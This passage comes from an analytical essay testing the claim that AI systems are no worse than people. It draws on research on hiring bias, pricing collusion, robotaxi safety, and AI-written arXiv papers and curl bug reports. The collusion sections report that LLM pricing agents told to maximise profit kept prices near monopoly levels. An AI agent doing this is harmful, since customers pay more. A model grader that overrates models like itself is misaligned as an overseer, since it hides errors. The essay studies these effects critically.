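However, a no-worse argument needs to compare AI with people, not with chance. Two students who both get a question wrong will often pick the same tempting answer, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often people do this. They do cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

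The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it also doesn't show how often a second model misses the first one's errors. Kim and colleagues tested that separately by having one model grade the others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. An automated overseer that works this way would undercount errors.

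### Applicants whom nearly every model rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get none.

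Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and real employers who can't fill a post keep looking. In a second simulation, each employer had one job and each applicant could accept only one offer. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found work got employers they liked better, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by seven when employers' preferences were random. Employers did worst with a shared model, more often missing the applicants whom human raters considered best.

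Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models which of two invented applicants to interview for a job. They created 760 pairs of applicants across 76 occupations. In each pair, they varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest different races, sexes and ages, and asked each model about every version 20 times. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more often.

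The models excluded 5.6% of applicants before their developers trained them to follow instructions, and the finished versions excluded 17.3%. For comparison, ten independent coin tosses would exclude about 1%, and ten models in perfect agreement would exclude about half, since one applicant in each pair has to lose.

Most of the increase probably reflects better judgment. The applicants' qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in the finished models' choices, up from 9.3%, and it isn't an error for a weaker applicant to lose everywhere to a stronger one. The age gap is harder to defend, because the finished models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 and over and 14.5% of equally qualified applicants aged 35 and under.

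Bone and colleagues did not give the same pairs to human recruiters, but contrasted their results with a study by Kline and colleagues, which found that discrimination by large American employers varied greatly from one company to another. This suggests that an applicant rejected because of human bias is more likely to succeed elsewhere than one rejected because of a model's bias, but it doesn't show how many applicants nine out of ten recruiters would reject. Testing ten recruiters on each pair would show this, and the no-worse argument for AI hiring can't be settled without a similar test. The models were also fairly small, with downloadable weights, and were given short profiles instead of full résumés.

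### High prices that nobody agreed on

In the next experiments, customers could be harmed even if the agents made different choices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simple learning programs compete as sellers. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

Each program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each of 15 prices, depending on what both sellers charged last time. It starts by choosing prices at random, updates the table after every round, and gradually shifts to the prices with the highest estimates. A program that undercuts its rival earns more at first. But if the rival also cuts its price, several less profitable rounds follow, and the estimate for undercutting falls. The programs eventually learned to respond to a price cut by lowering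 their own prices for a limited time and then returning to high prices.

By the end, the programs were making 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with normal competition. This was not just a failure to learn how to compete, because programs that could not remember past prices, or that gave little weight to future profits, charged close to the competitive price. However, the learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so a real company would have lost a lot of money while its program experimented.

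Language models removed that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of agents in plain English to maximize long-term profit, and the agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

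Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. They paused some runs, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue. It then set substantially higher prices. In later tests, the much more capable GPT-5.2 also reached high prices.

Testing the model and its instructions is still not enough to predict the price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw both sellers' past prices and set a new price every round. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they saw only a summary of their own profits and set the probabilities of charging different prices over the next 25 rounds.

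These experiments compare agents' prices with the price in a textbook competitive market, which is a stricter baseline than human sellers, who also try to avoid price wars. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) cites laboratory experiments that included people. In two of them, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In a third, markets with both people and algorithms had lower prices than markets with people alone, because the people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

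### A human among the pricing agents

Collina and colleagues also proved how much difference a few human sellers can make. In their model, many sellers offer the same product, the cheapest seller wins all the customers, and AI agents have settled on strategies that keep the price at the monopoly level. One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand. They assume this person learns from experience well enough to earn, in the long run, about as much as the best fixed price would have earned.

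The agents keep prices high by threatening to punish any seller who undercuts them. If ten sellers share the profit, a typical one gets about a tenth of it, so the threat works only if undercutting would earn a seller no more than that. The punishment must therefore push prices very low. If a human seller undercuts them anyway, the agents carry out the punishment, and customers get the low prices.

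If the human's profit was no higher than the median before, the average price with N sellers then falls to at most roughly (1 + ln N)/N of the monopoly price, which is about 33% for ten sellers and 6% for 100. If several sellers set prices by hand, a separate limit holds regardless of which sellers they are or what the AI agents do.

| Sellers who set prices by hand | Highest possible long-run price, compared with a monopoly |
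|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 2 | 74% |

The table weakens the marginal form of the argument. Each seller who hands pricing to an AI can say that most of the market has already done so, but the last few human sellers may be the ones who protect customers. If so, evidence from a half-automated market would not reliably show what would happen in a fully automated one, just as a trial with five AI drivers would not have revealed the jam that occurred with 15.

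But the human sellers must compete, and a shopkeeper who sees that everyone is earning well may prefer to leave prices alone. The result for a single human also assumes that the agents keep their earlier strategies. Collina and colleagues show that if agents know about the human and adjust to them, the price can stay close to the monopoly level however many sellers there are. This becomes more realistic as agents get better at adapting to their rivals.

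### What the simulations leave out

The road experiment involved no real commutes. People received £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 for short trips, and the agents had no clients. A real client whose agent wasted half an hour every morning would probably complain or start driving again, and the developer would change the prompt. High prices are less likely to be corrected, because the companies that own the agents profit from them and customers may not know what a competitive price would be. Collusion is therefore more likely than the traffic jam to persist outside simulations, but only field data, such as real petrol prices, can show whether it does.

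Most of these experiments also used copies of one model, but real competitors often buy their models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed the cheapest models from four providers in markets with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| The four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
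| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Mixing the models could raise or lower prices, but with 20 runs per market, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its single-model markets after a correction for the number of comparisons. The market with one of each model was nearly competitive, while Gemini and Claude together came closer to a monopoly's profits than either did alone. In the GPT row, the agents let prices drift so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits would therefore have found no collusion in the market with the highest prices.

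Differences in goals and information may protect customers more reliably than differences in brand. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two identical agents aiming for long-term profit raised prices to 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent aimed only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly helped, as prices still rose by 21%. Three agents raised prices by 36%, more than two did, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%.

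Real markets also have regulators, who can change the rules when prices rise. *Institutional AI* (2026) is one of the few experiments to include something like a regulator. According to Lee's summary, telling the agents in their prompts not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. A company can add that instruction to its own agent's prompt, but this kind of enforcement needs an authority with power over all the sellers.

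## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Most of the experiments with groups of agents took place in simulations, but driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Their crash record is the best real-world evidence for the replacement form of the argument. Outsiders can also check it, because companies in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

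By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around five American cities. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo produces these figures itself, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

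| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly. They account for chance variation in those counts, but not for a badly chosen baseline.

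The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did (95% interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with nonfatal injuries (68% to 89%).

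### How to build a human baseline

Human drivers fail to report many of their crashes, especially minor ones, while for most of this period Waymo had to report any physical contact. In 41% of the collisions it reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 64 of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos. Counting only those 64, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, but it would have been about 80% higher if all 372 had counted. The judgments are subjective, but human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the other 308 incidents for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

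NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises human drivers' injury crash rate by about 47% before comparing it with its own. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

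A comparison can also mislead if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, not 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi that is as safe as a human driver appear nearly twice as dangerous.

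Location matters even more. The two analyses use very different human rates for San Francisco.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | Baseline of Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, it would raise the figure from 1.27 to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and busy central streets have more crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland.

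Waymo's choice of baseline is more reasonable for a taxi that works mainly in the city center, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends on that choice. Against the lower baseline, with no correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be 47%. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its own count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported.

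Both baselines exclude freeways and include everyone who drives on the remaining roads, drunk or sober. They are the right baselines for asking how Waymo changes the safety of today's streets. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different one, but Waymo knows of no public data on crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The closest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

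Injuries fell partly because about half of the crashed Waymos that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rarely hit the car in front. Other drivers still hit them from behind fairly often, which a better robotaxi can only partly prevent.

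These comparisons don't show that driverless cars in general are safer, because Waymo is the only American operator that publishes the mileage needed to make them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports, but this method can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

### Why deaths need more miles

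Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers, so it takes a very long time to show that robotaxis have fewer. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles.

If a robotaxi company's cars had fatal crashes at the human rate of one per 45 million miles, the chance of having none in n miles would be e^(−n/45 million). That chance falls to 5% at about 136 million miles, so a company with no fatal crashes would need that many miles to show, at the 5% level, that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. It would need 215 million miles with one fatal crash and 286 million with two. At 271 million miles, Waymo could therefore pass this test with one fatal crash but not with two. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage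 too low for a statistically significant result.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, about half the rate on the city streets in the IIHS study. At 1.1, even a perfect record would have to cover about 270 million miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more evidence when it is only slightly safer. The next table shows how many miles such a car must drive to have an 80% chance of passing a test that a car as dangerous as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time.

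| True crash rate, compared with human drivers | Miles to show fewer fatal crashes | Miles to show fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | 290 million | 4 million |
| 50% lower | 900 million | 13 million |
| 20% lower | 6.5 billion | 95 million |
| 10% lower | 27 billion | 400 million |

Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would take more than 30 years to show that fatal crashes were 20% rarer than with human drivers. Injury crashes are nearly 70 times as common as fatal ones, so a difference in their rate can be detected much sooner. But using injury crashes to predict deaths requires assuming that both fall by a similar proportion. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

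The software also changes while the miles add up. Waymo combines all its versions in one record. This is standard practice in car safety research, and it is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in driverless car safety, doubts that this is guaranteed. According to the website Intelligibberish (2026), he noted that Waymo had moved towards software that learns the whole driving task from data, so miles driven by the old system may not predict how the new one behaves.

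### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of the company's cars failed to stop properly for a bus in Georgia. Waymo found that its cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on.

Waymo updated its software on November 17 and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more violations that month and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pickup and drop-off times. Waymo declined. In December, it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the software update. By late January, the district had documented 23 violations,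 some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. By the time Austin's cameras had caught Waymos 19 times, the city had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. But far more people than Waymos drive in Austin, and School Transportation News reports that one in four Waymos had illegally passed a bus, compared with one in 263 other vehicles.

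That comparison makes Waymo look about 65 times worse, but it isn't quite fair either. A robotaxi may be on the road all day and meet many more buses than a car parked outside an office. The best measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped bus that end in a violation, which can't be calculated from citation counts.

One of these cases shows how hard it can be to say what the machine did wrong. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A count of violations would include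 one for Waymo and five for people, but Waymo's violation involved a kind of failure that ordinary cars don't have, in which a remote worker gives the car a wrong answer.

The fix also seems to have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A later change may have worked, because Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

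These violations would affect Waymo's crash rate only if a car hit something. When the school district's police complained that children were less safe, the company answered that its cars had one twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That is a good reason to keep robotaxis in Austin, but it does little to justify refusing to keep them away from schools for a few hours a day, which would have preserved most of the benefit.

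### Other harms that crash rates miss

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that the answers were late. Cars stood still at intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

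The staff could handle an ordinary day's requests but couldn't keep up when many errors arrived at once. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but they don't all depend on the same office for help. Waymo's crash statistics include collisions with its stopped cars, but not delays without a collision, such as when a stalled car holds up an ambulance. They also leave out crashes that a Waymo may have contributed to without contact, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits someone else. The human baseline leaves out such crashes too, but the comparison could still mislead if robotaxis cause them more or less often than people do.

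The comparison also leaves out freeways, and even an excellent record on city streets would not reveal a fault that appears only on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognize closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, and that every recalled car had the fault.

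A crash rate per mile does not show whether people travel more miles. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, it replaces no human driving, and any crashes it has add to the total. Waymo responds that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this ignores what the rides replace. Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the gain.

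### Slightly better, or careful and competent

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes the best-known case for allowing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across hundreds of possible futures. Allowing them earlier nearly always saved more lives in the long run, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

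About 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of the driving, about 370 of those people might have lived. By this rough calculation, waiting ten years for a better car would mean about 3,700 more deaths, and the cars might improve more slowly without experience on real roads.

The weakest part of this case is that a regulator has to know that the cars are 10% safer. Showing this for deaths would take about 27 billion miles of driving, so the cars would have to be in wide use before there was enough evidence to justify it. Data on injury crashes could show a 10% improvement after about 400 million miles, which is still more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. RAND's argument also depends on the public tolerating the early crashes. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise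 took its driverless cars off the road, and its driverless program never recovered.

Koopman argues that, besides a better average, a company should have to show that its cars do not drive negligently, that they do not shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians and children, and that it fixes known faults promptly. On this view, saving ten lives on the highway does not excuse running a stop sign, just as a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for operating drunk. Waymo does well on the second condition, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The school-bus cases are a problem under the first and third.

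Koopman's conditions do not require regulators to ban Waymo entirely for passing school buses. A regulator could restrict the cars near schools until the fault was fixed and let them drive everywhere else. A condition as strict as a total ban could lead to more deaths, because many passengers would go back to human drivers, who have more injury crashes and also pass school buses.

Britain has chosen a stricter baseline than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard excludes drunk and reckless drivers, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver may not meet it. Suppose that 5% of driving is reckless and ten times as dangerous as the rest. Careful drivers would then have a crash rate 31% below the average, and a car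 with a rate 20% below the average would still be more dangerous than they are. Waymo's reductions of 68% to 82% would easily meet the stricter standard.

The phrase comes from British traffic law, under which driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that standard to each particular occasion, so a good record is no defense for passing a stopped school bus. Under the new safety principles, the standard could apply to individual occasions, to the average crash rate, or to both. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

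## Field data on pricing algorithms and machine-made submissions

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change to the government in real time, for a public database that helps drivers find the cheapest petrol nearby. Economists have used these records to check whether pricing software raises prices in a real market, as pricing agents did in simulations.

### Petrol stations with and without rivals

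No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how stations behaved. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four signs in a summary with the same title: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to shocks in crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to shocks in local weather. One sudden change could have many causes, so the economists counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four signs changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when, judging by suppliers' advertising, the software became widely available in Germany.

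Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. An ambitious manager might buy it and raise margins for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore used adoption across each station's brand, such as Shell or Aral. If many of a brand's stations had adopted, headquarters had probably made adoption cheaper for all of them, whatever the local manager was like. They estimated that the software raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15% on average. This estimate would be wrong if headquarters had changed its pricing strategy in some other way at the same time.

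An earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), breaks the average down by the number of stations in a postcode area and shows marked differences.

| Stations in the area | Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | None |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per liter, or about 38% |

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose by about 4 cents per liter, or €2 on a 50-liter tank. The published version extends the result to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. It also uses a different method from the earlier version, which looked for three signs of adoption, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%. The estimate for areas where every station adopted hardly changed between versions, which makes it more convincing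 than the average.

Stations without rivals kept about the same average margins after adopting the software, and their highest prices fell, so some of their customers may have benefited. If the software had raised margins elsewhere by forecasting demand better, these stations should have gained too. The higher margins seem to come from how competing stations responded to each other's prices. Once both stations in an area had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

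Undercutting is unprofitable when a rival responds quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 8 cents, earning €80 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, sells 1,500 liters an hour and earns €105. If the rival takes five hours to match the cut, the first station gains €125. If both then keep the lower price for ten hours, it loses €100 compared with the old price, leaving a net gain of €25. If the rival's software matches the cut within six minutes, the first station gains at most €2.50 and still loses €100 over the next ten hours.

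Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted pricing programs. The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned that price cuts are unprofitable, much as the simple programs of Calvano and colleagues did, because programs that were just bad at competing would have raised margins at once.

Anyone who judged this pricing software one adopter at a time would have approved it. The first station in a two-station area could show that the software left its margins unchanged. The second could argue that one more user would make little difference because its rival already used such software, but margins rose only once both stations had adopted it. A six-month trial with both stations would also have shown no increase.

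The baseline was already imperfect competition. German regulators set up the price database because they suspected stations of keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. The same database now lets software track every rival's price, so a measure meant to help drivers may also have helped the software. The records don't show which program each station used, and the economists know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law. Clark and Ershov point out that most competition laws focus on communication between rivals, which these programs don't need. They suggest that authorities find out which programs stations use and test in simulated markets whether those programs tend to punish price cuts.

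People may also undo an algorithm's effect on prices if they stay involved. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Prices were higher at first when participants handed over control completely. In later rounds, participants overrode or undercut the algorithm, prices fell and fewer people used it. The paper found only limited evidence that algorithms encourage collusion when people choose whether to adopt them. This is less reassuring for petrol, because the suppliers of the German software say most customers let it run without human intervention.

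### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

In the petrol market, the pricing software changed how competitors behaved. Volume alone can cause trouble for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, because many of them rely on the effort of producing a submission to limit how many they receive.

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announces a new arXiv policy, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people who went far above it. But in September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. These led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

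From October 1, 2026, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a "stopgap" while it improved its tools and procedures. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years.

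One month is too short to show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen even more without it. But its effect will probably be small, because a cap of two papers a month doesn't restrict people who submit only one or two, however many of them there are. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement.

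Avasthi (2026), in a blog post written with the help of Claude, objects that the cap makes the amount of science published each month depend on how much time moderators have. Someone who uses AI to get from a question to a result in days still chooses the questions and judges the results, and even their rejected papers count towards the limit. This is a fair criticism, since the cap treats a third paper the same whether it is excellent or worthless. But moderators' time is limited with or without a cap. If arXiv took every submission, everyone who submits would wait longer, including people with one paper a year.

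It is hard to say how much of the growth AI tools caused. September submissions doubled between 2016 and 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, or about 9.6% a year. At that pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so roughly 15,600 were above the old trend. AI tools probably account for many of these, but AI is also a booming subject. Avasthi notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and some of those papers would have been written without AI tools. The totals can't separate these two effects or show whether the average paper got worse, though the moderators would be overloaded even if it had not.

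### How curl's bug bounty ended

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still leads it. For years the project paid a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reported a real security flaw. In September 2025, it was receiving three or four reports a week, and a team of seven experienced developers dealt with them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Checking a single report could take several of them anything from hours to days.

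Such a bounty works as long as writing a report takes effort. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a real flaw, and somebody has a hunch with a 1% chance of being right. Reporting it would earn $10 on average, so a person who needs a day to write it up won't bother. If a chatbot can write it up in a minute, it makes sense to send in a hundred such hunches. If each report takes the team three hours to check, the team works 300 hours to find, on average, one real flaw.

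During 2025, curl received more and more reports like this. LWN, a news site for programmers, describes several remedies Stenberg tried. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but not enough. On February 1, 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

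Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI, and they were good. About 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Of the rest, a larger share than before described some other kind of bug. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

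Ending the bounty can't be the only reason the reports got better, because AI models also improved over those months. Money was also not the main reason people were sending so many reports by then, since they sent more when they were paid nothing.

| Period | New security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 2 a week |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| May 2026 | More than 7 a week, including 18 in a single day |
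| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days |

The last row shows a peak, not a typical week. The May figures come from Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) and weekly email of May 18, and the October figures come from the email of October 24.

Judged one at a time, the AI-assisted reports of 2026 passed the no-worse test. But if the number of reports grows four or five times and the share of real flaws stays the same, the team has four or five times as many reports to check and flaws to fix. Someone has to write a patch for each real flaw, find out when it first appeared, and publish an advisory. By May, Stenberg was spending almost every day on this work and was worried about the team's health. In October, the project published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, after pausing work on new reports for a few days to prepare it.

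Users still benefit from the repairs. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, commented under Stenberg's April post that some of the bugs people were now reporting had been there for more than ten years. Fixing them early might save work later, because a new feature could have made them dangerous. On this view, the surge in reports comes from a backlog of old bugs that will eventually run out. Stenberg was less sure, because developers keep adding new flaws and the tools keep getting better at finding them.

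### Forty-five findings in one email

In autumn 2026, curl joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source programs for security flaws. On November 5, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what the team concluded about them.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
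| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had therefore found something real in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. Earlier in 2026, the figure for security reports in general was roughly 60%, counting both ordinary bugs and confirmed vulnerabilities. By this measure, the scanner was much more accurate than the people who usually write to curl, most of whom also use AI. But it too often classified ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In the completely wrong case, it had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

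Stenberg argues in favor of the service that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, other people with similar tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. That seems likely, given how many such people there are. However, no user had ever run into most of the problems the scan found, and Stenberg was thinking of leaving the program if later scans produced equally trivial results.

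### More flaws found than fixed

Many projects are receiving more reports, so it matters whether their users are becoming safer. A steady share of exploited flaws doesn't show that they are. If the number of newly recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 a year and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

Even that would not prove that users are less safe. Recording a flaw doesn't create it. Attackers may have used some of these flaws unnoticed before they were recorded, and may exploit some of them later. Settling the question would require counting successful attacks, including those that exploit unrecorded flaws.

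Repairs are a clearer problem. curl had dealt with 30 of the scanner's 41 real findings within two weeks, but it has full-time developers, which many small projects lack. In April, Stenberg expected some projects to struggle with the growing backlog unless more people joined them.

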